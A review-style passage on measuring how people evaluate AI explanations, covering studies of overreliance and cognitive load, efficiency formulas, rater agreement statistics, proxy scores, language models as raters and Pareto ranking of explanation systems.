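*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that people rated their cognitive load lower, and relied on the AI more, when it showed high confidence than when it showed low confidence. This result fits more than one row, since people may have stopped checking because of the high confidence, or the high-confidence cases may have been easier.

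### When other ratings change but effort does not

*Thought Flow Nets* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2021) compared three ways of showing a question-answering system's output. Participants saw either a single answer, the system's three most probable answers, or a "thought flow", in which the system revises its answer step by step (Schuff's dissertation also describes this method). In one thought flow, the system was asked which South African politician won a presidential election with 277 votes. It first answered Kgalema Motlanthe and then changed its answer to Jacob Zuma. Each answer appeared with the sentence it came from.

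All 55 participants used all three formats, with ten HotpotQA questions for each. They wrote their own answer to every question and rated how well they understood the system and how much its answer helped them. After each set of ten, they rated their mental effort using the same question as in the 2022 study.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Felt understanding | Higher with three answers or a thought flow than with one answer |
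| Rated helpfulness | Higher with three answers or a thought flow than with one answer |
| Quality of participants' own answers (F1) | Highest with a thought flow, then three answers, then one |
| Time | Longer with three answers than with one |
| Mental effort | No significant difference (p = 0.63) |

Participants who saw thought flows gave better answers for the same effort, but this gain in efficiency doesn't show that they judged the answers better. The researchers stopped each thought flow at its best answer, which they could identify only because they knew the right one. Participants who copied the final answer without judging it would therefore also have done better than those who copied a single answer.

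The effort result is also weaker than it looks. Each person gave one effort rating per format, compared with ten ratings of understanding and ten of helpfulness, so a small difference in effort would have been harder to detect. Participants also rated only the effort of judging the system's answer, although they had to produce their own answer too.

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 participants to rate their effort after every answer. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers to questions about short passages. Separate groups saw different explanations, which always supported the answer shown. Some saw highlighted words chosen by people or by one of two algorithms, while others saw only the answer highlighted in the passage. Others saw text written by people or by ChatGPT, or an extract from the passage. Two other groups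 saw no explanation.

Effort depended on whether the AI's answer was right (p < 0.001) but not significantly on the type of explanation (p = 0.17 for highlights and 0.22 for text). People found right answers easier to judge, and rated the explanations for them as more helpful and better in quality. They accepted 95% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones.

The questions the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people, so Pafla and colleagues measured how well the groups without explanations did on each question. Their results held when they accounted for this difficulty. Another possibility is that people worked harder because something seemed wrong. In that case, high effort on wrong answers would be a good sign, and an explanation that removed that effort might be hiding the error. Comparing the effort of people who accepted a wrong answer with the effort of those who rejected it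 would help test this.

The result also complicates comparisons between whole systems. Suppose people rate their effort at 3 for right answers and 5 for wrong ones, whatever the explanation looks like. A system that is right 80% of the time then averages 3.4, while one that is right half the time averages 4. The more accurate system seems to have easier explanations, although the explanations made no difference. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the systems' ratings separately for right and wrong answers.

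The type of explanation did affect other measures. Participants rated words highlighted by people as more helpful than words highlighted by either algorithm. They took longer to use the highlights from one algorithm, integrated gradients, than the human ones. The integrated gradients group also had the highest accuracy, at 81%, although accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's unhelpful highlights made people examine the answers more carefully. Across participants, those who found the explanations more helpful tended to judge answers less accurately (a correlation of −0.26).

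With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of explanation type on effort. The two groups without explanations can be compared with the others only on accuracy and time, so the study can't show whether any of the explanations reduced effort.

### Checking as a cost

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip both and accept the answer.

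To test this, they ran five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the studies it was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

Instead of asking people to rate their effort, the researchers changed how much work checking required:

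- **Harder mazes.** Highlighted paths did not reduce overreliance in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, but they did in mazes of 50 × 50.
- **Harder explanations.** Some people saw the path as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw highlights, and about as many as people with no explanation.
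- **More obvious errors.** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.
- **Higher pay.** People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The written directions contained the same information as the highlights, so the difference in results came from how much work it took to use that information. The result for pay shows that people could check more carefully when they had more to gain. An effort rating from a study with no bonus may therefore reflect how little the participants cared about the answer.

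The AI's errors were unusually easy to expose, because a path that goes through a wall must be wrong. A fluent explanation defending a wrong answer may contain no error that obvious, so making the explanation easier to read would not necessarily make the answer easier to check.

### Putting a price on effort

In the last of the five studies, the researchers measured how much an explanation was worth to people with a method called cognitive effort discounting. The method relies on choices about pay instead of ratings:

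1. Participants practise with the AI, so they know what the task is like with an explanation and without one.
2. They choose between two versions of the next maze. They can have the AI's suggestion alone for 100 credits, or the suggestion with an explanation for 50.
3. If they choose the explanation, the pay for that version goes down. If they choose the suggestion alone, the pay for the version with the explanation goes up. The other version always pays 100.
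4. After five choices, the pay for the version with the explanation should be close to the point where the participant finds both versions equally attractive.
5. The researchers subtract this final amount from 100. The result is the pay that the participant would give up to have the explanation.

Suppose someone takes the explanation at 50 credits, refuses it at 25 and 37.5, then takes it at 43.75 and 40.6. Their cutoff is between 37.5 and 40.6 credits, so the final estimate is the midpoint, about 39. The explanation is worth about 61 credits to them.

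Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the procedure as a search that halves the remaining range each time, as in this example, but their printed formula works differently. If *R*ₜ is the current offer, the next offer is (*R*ₜ + 100) / 2 after a refusal and (*R*ₜ + *R*ₜ₋₁) / 2 after an acceptance. Someone who accepts 50 and then 25 would next be offered 37.5, although they had just agreed to less. For a person who always chose the explanation, the formula gives a value of 67 credits, compared with 98 under the halving method. The formula may be a misprint, but if the software used it, the study underestimated the strongest preferences.

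The 76 participants were split between two comparisons. Highlighted paths were worth 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones (95% credible interval 5 to 29). In medium mazes, highlights were worth 19 credits more than written directions (10 to 28). At the study's exchange rate, 19 credits came to about two cents. Participants therefore valued explanations more when they were easier to use and when the task was harder.

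The researchers call this value "subjective utility", an economic term that is broader than explanation utility. It also covers more than effort, because participants earned credits only for correct answers. Suppose a participant expects to be right 60% of the time with the suggestion alone and 90% of the time with the explanation. They would earn about as much on average from 67 credits per correct answer with the explanation as from 100 without it, so they would give up 33 credits even if the explanation saved them no effort.

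The paper also describes the 100-credit option inconsistently, sometimes as working with the AI's suggestion and sometimes as working alone. A person working alone has to solve the maze, while a person with a suggestion can accept it without checking. Someone who never checks has no use for an explanation and should take the 100 credits every time. So a low price, like a low effort rating, may mean that a person finds the task easy or that they don't check the AI's suggestion.

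### Making people think first

If people skip checking because it takes effort, designers can make checking easier or make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried the latter. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates. One group worked without AI. Two groups saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a note when the AI was uncertain. The remaining three had to do something before they saw the AI's advice:

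- **On demand:** click a button to see the suggestion and explanation.
- **Update:** make a decision alone, then see the AI's advice and decide whether to change it.
- **Wait:** look at the meal for 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

These three designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People relied less on wrong suggestions in the conditions they found more difficult, trusted less and liked less. Choosing the design rated easiest would probably have let more errors through.

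More effort doesn't guarantee better judgement either. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing designs also made people rely less on correct suggestions, so people may not have become better at telling them from incorrect ones. A difficulty rating can also rise for reasons unrelated to thinking, such as boredom during a 30-second wait.

Averages can also hide differences between people. The forcing designs most helped participants with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy demanding mental work. Someone who enjoys such work may use a forced pause to examine the meal, while someone who doesn't may just wait for the answer, yet both could report that the task was difficult.

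### Whether some types of explanation take less effort

In *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) found bigger differences between types of explanation than Pafla and colleagues did. Among 271 prospective physicians doing a COVID-19 task, the type of explanation strongly influenced cognitive load, performance and the time taken. Local explanations, which explain a single prediction rather than the whole model, performed best overall.

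Earlier findings conflict too. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, cites one paper that argues any explanation can reduce mental effort and another that found no significant difference between AI with and without explanations. Some of this disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. Pafla and colleagues used passages of at most 175 words, so even a good explanation could save people little reading. An explanation can help or hinder people more in a medical case.

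Effort ratings also depend on how the questions are worded. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 698 people to rank six explanations of a decision, such as the refusal of a loan. One explanation listed every cause, while others gave only the main difference from another case. People ranked the complete explanation poorly for extraneous load because it made important information harder to pick out. But they ranked it best for germane load, measured by asking how much an explanation helped them understand the reason for the decision.

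That second question is close to the consistency statement, although the study counts it as a measure of cognitive load. Averaging the two rankings into one load score would have hidden the most useful finding, that people found the complete explanation harder to take in but learned more from it. Because participants ranked the explanations against one another, the results don't show whether any explanation took much effort.

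### Checking what language models write

Most recent studies of language models are too small to settle much, but they show how an effort score for a whole task can miss the effort of checking. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) tested a system that interviews users about what they want and then writes the prompt for them. Four people used both this system and ordinary conversation with a model. Their average rating of mental demand was 27.5 out of 100 with the system, compared with 47.5 in ordinary conversation. The researchers also recorded brain activity and estimated mental load from the ratio of two types of brain wave. Estimated load fell least, by 7%, while people were checking the output against their criteria, which they had to do however good the prompt was.

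In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), 13 people took a timed test with an assistant that did or did not adapt its answers to their expertise. With adapted answers, average ratings rose from 5.00 to 5.31 for mental demand and fell from 4.53 to 4.38 for effort. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the adapted assistant was more demanding because it replied more slowly and gave novices longer answers with more examples. A novice might need those examples to check an answer but find them a burden when time is short.

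Schröppel designed his labelled reasoning steps to reduce extraneous load, but he measured ease of use instead of mental effort. He recommends that future studies measure cognitive load directly. His participants found the labelled steps easier to use but did not judge solutions any better. An effort rating might have shown whether they found the checking itself easier, but he would still have needed to know who read the steps.

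### Combining effort and performance

Education researchers often combine performance and effort into a single efficiency score:

E = (z_performance − z_effort) / √2.

A z-score is how many standard deviations a result is above or below the average, so it puts accuracy and effort on the same scale. E is positive when performance is high relative to effort and negative when performance is relatively low. On a graph with the two z-scores as its axes, the size of E is a point's distance from the diagonal where the z-scores are equal, which is why the formula divides by √2.

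In a hypothetical study, half of the AI's answers are right. On average, participants judge 60% of the answers correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and rate their effort at 5 out of 9, with a standard deviation of 2. The table compares two explanation formats and a person who accepts every answer without reading anything.

| | Judged correctly | Effort | z_performance | z_effort | E |
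|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 70% | 6.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.14 |
| Format B | 60% | 4.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.35 |
| Accepts everything unread | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.06 |

Format B looks more efficient than format A, although people judge answers less accurately with format B. The person who reads nothing gets by far the best score. Low effort raises the score whatever the reason for it, so researchers should calculate the score only after checking that people were actually judging the answers.

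The formula also sets the relative weight of accuracy and effort by their standard deviations, so nobody chose this weighting. Here, 20 percentage points of accuracy count as much as two points on the effort scale because those are the standard deviations. If the standard deviation for accuracy were 8 points instead of 20, format A would have a z-score of 1.25 for performance and an efficiency of 0.39. It would then score higher than format B, even with accuracy and effort unchanged.

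Herm ranked explanations with a version of this score that also includes time. appliedAI's *Effects of XAI on perception trust and acceptance*, a set of seminar slides, gives the formula as

E = (z_performance × z_time − z_effort) / √2.

If this is the exact formula, it can produce odd results, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A format one standard deviation above average on both performance and time gets a product of 1, the same as a format one standard deviation below average on both. Reporting accuracy, time and effort separately avoids the problem.

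Format B can still make sense when mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, such as when someone is sorting search results and will reread the important ones later. It can also make sense if people would give up on format A. Suppose everyone reads format B, but some users find format A too tiring and accept its answers unread. Those users judge only 50% correctly, so if more than half of users do this, average accuracy with format A falls below format B's 60%.

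If the answers are drug doses, however, format B leads to ten more misjudged doses in every hundred, and a lower effort rating can't make up for that. In such cases, researchers can set a limit on how many wrong answers people may accept, rule out any format that exceeds it, and choose the remaining format that takes the least effort.

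## How reliable and how distinct the ratings are, and what can replace them

Anyone using ratings to choose between explanation formats needs to know whether other people would rate them similarly. Five people rated each system in the 2022 study, and they often disagreed.

### Agreement between raters

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

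kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people each accept 80% of a system's answers and agree with each other on 80% of them. If they had decided independently, both would have accepted 64% of the answers and both would have rejected 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.38. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Weighted kappa, used for graded scales, treats a 6 and a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 7.

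Schuff and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.42 for whether the answer was correct, 0.33 for consistency and 0.30 for utility. The standard deviation was 1.88 points for utility and 2.13 for consistency, on scales from 1 to 7.

These values would be low for a study that needed a dependable label for each explanation. Schuff and colleagues say they wanted people's opinions, which naturally differ. For instance, a geographer and a beginner can honestly rate the same explanation 2 and 6 for utility.

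That reply explains only part of the disagreement. Kappa also falls when people interpret a statement differently or click without thinking, and kappa alone can't distinguish these causes. Agreement was only moderate even on whether an answer was correct, which is a matter of fact, so differences in taste can't explain all of the disagreement. Researchers could ask the same people to rate some explanations again a week later, because real differences of opinion should persist while careless answers would change.

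### How many raters are enough

An average of several ratings is more reliable than a single rating because individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates by how much. If r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters, the reliability of their average is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the formula for standardised alpha, with raters in place of statements. If r were 0.30, five raters would give 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68, and fifteen would give 4.5 / 5.2, or about 0.87. Reaching 0.90 would take 21 raters.

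The value of 0.30 is an assumption, because weighted kappa equals the reliability of one rater only under certain conditions. The formula also assumes that everyone rates the same explanations and that their errors are independent. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the raters share. And if half of the readers are experts who rate an explanation 1 and half are beginners who rate it 7, the average of 4 can be very reliable without reflecting either group's opinion.

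The figure of 0.68 does not apply to individual explanations in the 2022 study. Each system had five raters, but they gave 125 ratings across 100 explanations, an average of 1.25 each. The score for any one explanation is therefore hardly more reliable than one person's rating.

### Whether utility and consistency are separate

Two ratings with different names may measure much the same thing. A common way to check is factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could explain why some measures rise and fall together. A measure "loads" on a factor if it follows that factor closely.

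Schuff and colleagues ran a factor analysis on their ratings and proxy scores, and utility and consistency loaded on the same factor as usability. Participants may have formed one general opinion of each system and expressed it in all three ratings, or the systems that were good in one respect may usually have been good in the others. The published results leave out mental effort, so we can't tell from them whether it is distinct. The paper also doesn't state whether each case in the analysis was a system, a person or a single rating, which makes the loadings hard to interpret.

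The correlation between mean utility and mean consistency depends heavily on which systems a study includes. It is 0.85 across the ten real systems and 0.83 across all fifteen, but it rises to 0.98 without the system that gives random answers and correct facts. Nearly all the evidence that people separate the two constructs therefore comes from this one artificial system, which five people rated.

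One clear case is enough to show that the two ratings can diverge. To find out how often they do in practice, or how many factors there are, researchers would need many more than fifteen systems, with explanations that differ in one respect at a time.

HGN and IRC, two real systems from the leaderboard, both had a mean utility of 6.3, but their mental effort ratings were 4.2 and 5.8. There were so few effort ratings that this is only weak evidence that one explanation can be as helpful as another but more tiring.

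### One statement or several

A questionnaire with several statements per construct lets researchers check whether people answer them consistently and reduces the effect of any one badly worded statement, but it takes a lot of work to develop. For *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues interviewed experts, held two focus groups with lay people, ran a pilot study with 89 participants, and then collected ratings from 1,440 people to find the factors and test them. They had drafted the statements under three headings (understanding, measurement and faithfulness), but the final scale has two factors in both of its versions, an eight-statement one for numerical features and a nine-statement one for categorical features.

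This scale measures whether people understand an input such as "income", not an explanation. The older scales are about explanations, but their totals mix several constructs. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale combines satisfaction, usefulness for one's goals and knowing when to trust a tool, so its total can't replace a utility rating. The System Causability Scale covers understanding, speed and the need for outside help, among other things.

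Furby and colleagues scored the System Causability Scale by dividing the sum of a person's answers by the maximum possible sum, so someone who chose the neutral option every time would score 0.6. In their blackjack experiment, one group that saw no explanations scored 0.74, as high as some of the groups that did see them. The highest score was 0.78. The ten-statement total hardly distinguishes people who saw explanations from people who didn't, so it is no better than one clear question.

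Even ratings on well-established scales can reflect something other than performance. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with a language model on three tasks. An introductory page described the model accurately, as stronger than it was, or as weaker than it was. Participants rated its usefulness, ease of use and intelligence on two standard questionnaires, before and after the tasks.

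People who had read the flattering description gave higher ratings at the start, and the gap narrowed with use but did not close. The change in their ratings depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, but not significantly on the quality of what they produced. They rated whole models rather than explanations, but a study of explanations could have the same problem if it introduced one system as "our new explainable AI".

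Long scales also take longer to complete. A person who rates 25 answers gives 50 ratings if utility and consistency have one statement each, and 300 if they have six each. A sensible compromise is to use single statements after each answer and a longer questionnaire at the end, then check whether the two lead to the same conclusions.

### Statistics for ordered, repeated ratings

Ratings from 1 to 7 are ordinal, which means that their order is known but the distances between them are not. The step from 6 to 7 may be harder to earn than the step from 3 to 4. Ratings from the same person are also related, because some people are generous and others strict. A standard test that treats 125 ratings from five people as 125 independent numbers will find "significant" differences too easily. If 30% of the variation lay between people, those ratings would carry about as much information as

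125 / (1 + 24 × 0.30) ≈ 15

independent ones.

In the experiment on thought flows, where a system revises its answer step by step, Schuff and colleagues used a cumulative link mixed model for the ratings of understanding and helpfulness. In its common logistic form, the model is

P(rating ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(tⱼ − s)).

Here, s is how favourable the participant's impression is, and tⱼ is the threshold between a rating of j and the next rating up. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so the distances between ratings can differ. The impression s is the sum of an effect of the explanation format and separate adjustments for the participant and the question.

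Suppose the threshold between 5 and 6 is 0.5. Someone with an impression s of 0 then has a 38% chance of giving a 6 or 7. If a better format raises s by 1, that chance rises to 62%. Adjusting for each participant prevents one generous rater from making a format look good. Adjusting for each question matters too, because people take difficulty into account. One participant in the 2022 study wrote "tricky question" and called it impressive that the system had answered correctly.

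Each person gave only one effort rating per format, so Schuff and colleagues compared these ratings with a Friedman test. The test ranks the formats within each person's ratings and checks whether some tend to rank higher. Someone who rates three formats 2, 3 and 4 therefore counts the same as someone who rates them 5, 7 and 9. The test requires each person to have used every format. When each person sees only one system, as in the 2022 study, the usual equivalent is the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the ratings together and so can't correct for people who rate strictly or generously.

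### Proxy scores

Since good ratings are expensive, many developers would prefer a score that a computer can calculate. In the 2022 study, most correlations between proxy scores and human ratings were below 0.5. Schuff and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares systems in pairs. A pair is concordant if the system with the higher score also has the higher rating, and discordant if it has the lower one. In its simplest form,

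tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

The nine ranked systems in the study form 36 pairs. In 10 pairs, the system with the higher joint F1, the leaderboard's ranking score, also had the higher mean utility. In 16 it had the lower mean utility, and in the other 10 the published means are equal. Tau is therefore (10 − 16) / 36, or −0.17. The same calculation for consistency gives 0.25. Among these systems, leaderboard rank was a very poor predictor of how useful people would find the explanations.

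A correlation across only ten systems is very uncertain, however. An ordinary correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9.

Schuff and colleagues also found that the link between joint F1 and the ratings weakened over about three years of submissions. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people make it their target. For instance, a team could train a system to copy the annotators' habits in choosing sentences, which would raise its F1 without helping readers.

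The correlation could also drop without the score getting any worse if later systems cluster near the top, because the differences between them would then be small compared with the noise in the ratings. The top five of the nine ranked systems had joint F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.77, while the other four ranged from 0.58 to 0.66. Either way, a proxy score that once matched people's ratings may not match them for newer systems, so researchers need to retest it periodically.

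Other proxy scores may do better. In *F1 is Not Enough!*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) ranked their three models by each automatic score and by how people judged the answers. People accepted fewer wrong answers from models with higher LocA and FARM scores, which measure how closely answer and explanation are linked (FARM was computed with up to four sentences deleted). They accepted more wrong answers from models with higher answer F1. Schuff et al. concluded that the new scores predict people's behaviour better than F1 does.

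Three models are too few to support this. They can be ranked in only three ways if an order and its reverse count as one. The measures of behaviour happened to produce all three, so every automatic score was bound to match or reverse at least one of them. The new scores did all point in the desired direction, but several are variants of the same calculation. Neither LocA nor this version of FARM matched the models' order for correct judgements overall.

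### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of explanations in the time it takes to recruit one participant. Several studies from 2026 compare language models' ratings with human ratings.

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models and 216 people rate explanations of film recommendations. Two of their six rating statements are close to the 2022 ones. "The explanation would help me to identify when the recommendations are wrong" resembles utility, and "The explanation helps me understand why I saw this recommendation" resembles consistency.

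The models' rankings correlated moderately with people's, but their ratings agreed poorly with people's. The level of agreement varied with the model's size and the construct. If people rate three explanations 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates them 5, 6 and 7, the model ranks them in the same order but scores each one three points higher. Such a model could help a designer decide which explanations to test on people, but not whether any of them is good enough.

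Wardatzky and colleagues also found that neither people nor models reliably noticed false content. This matters especially for ratings of understanding, because for 11 of the study's 18 explanation types, the model that wrote the text had no information about how the recommender had chosen the film and could only guess.

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.69 between one language model's ratings and people's. The study uses the language model's ratings to find differences between explanation methods, not as a direct substitute for human ratings. Faithfulness is one of its eight criteria, but the language model has no access to the inner workings of the model that made the prediction, so its faithfulness ratings have the same limits as a person's.

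How well models match people depends on the criterion. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and several language models judged 24 explanations of software failures. The models and people agreed well on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested what to do, but less well on whether it was brief enough. People also disagreed with one another about brevity. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Human experts agreed less about whether a plan for testing an explanation was sound than about other criteria, and models and people also agreed less on it (kappa 0.48). The researchers dropped that criterion from their official scores.

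Noise in human ratings limits how well any prediction can correlate with them. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.30, even a perfect prediction of the average opinion would correlate with that person's ratings at only √0.30, or 0.55. The limit would rise to about 0.93 if the prediction were compared with the average rating of fifteen people. Researchers who test a language model against one or two raters may therefore mistake noise in the human ratings for errors by the model.

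Other comparisons of model and human ratings are discouraging but small. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no significant correlation between three language models' ratings and those from a user study. The highest correlation was 0.50, but it seems to rest on only about twelve cases, too few to make it significant. Two of the models agreed closely with each other on how trustworthy explanations were (0.86), while the third agreed with neither. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models mostly reached fair agreement with one legal expert, but with 30 documents the figures were too uncertain to rely on. *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks* (Andersson and Wang, 2026) also found that people and models sometimes disagree about quality.

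Besides comparing ratings with people's judgments, researchers can test them against something they can check directly. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) does this with explanations of why an AI system denied a request. An explanation gives valid advice if changing exactly the facts it names would get the request allowed. When three language models rated whether the explanations gave correct reasons, they gave 84% to 89% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated valid advice from invalid advice. A randomly chosen valid explanation would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one only 56% to 62% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing.

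One of the models did far better, reaching 97%, when the researchers asked directly whether changing those facts would get the request allowed. Its ratings of overall quality scored 94% when the same prompt also asked about the outcome, but 89% when it rated quality alone, so part of its apparent skill in judging quality came from the earlier question about the outcome. Researchers who use language models as raters should therefore ask about something specific and checkable, and test each question by itself.

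Even then, a model would only be predicting the three ratings that people would give. It can check whether the sentences about Ghanzi support the figure of 900,000 km², but "helps me" and "helps me to understand" are about the reader. Mental effort is even harder to predict, since the closest criteria in these studies are simplicity and brevity.

### Ranking systems without averaging

If researchers want to average several ratings for each system, they need to put the ratings on a common scale, and their choice of scale can determine which system scores highest. The table shows three hypothetical systems.

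| System | Utility (1–7) | Consistency (1–7) | Effort (1–9, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| C | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

If researchers reverse the effort scale and average the three numbers, A scores 5.67 and B scores 5.60. If they first convert effort to a seven-point scale, the same explanations score 5.17 and 5.20, so B ranks higher.

Pareto ranking, which Schuff and colleagues recommend, avoids this choice. B dominates C because it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is better on utility and effort and B is better on consistency, so they share first rank and form the first Pareto front. Researchers then remove A and B and repeat the comparison, which puts C on the second front. The result is the same whichever scale they use for effort. A reader who cares most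 about consistency can choose B, and one who wants to save effort can choose A.

The method becomes less useful as the number of measures grows. If C were also the fastest of the three systems and the researchers added time as a fourth measure, all three would share first rank. If fifteen systems had random scores on unrelated measures, about three would share first rank on average with two measures, and about thirteen with six. The six measures in the 2022 study may partly explain why eight of its systems shared first rank. A team can also get its system into first rank by doing well on just one measure.

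Noise can have the same effect. IRC was on the first front although HGN did better on consistency, usability, effort, judged correctness and time. Both had a rounded mean utility of 6.3, so IRC must have reached the first front through a utility lead of less than 0.1 points. With five raters per system, that lead could easily be due to chance. Researchers can reduce this problem by ranking systems on only a few measures that matter for the decision and treating differences smaller than the likely error as ties.
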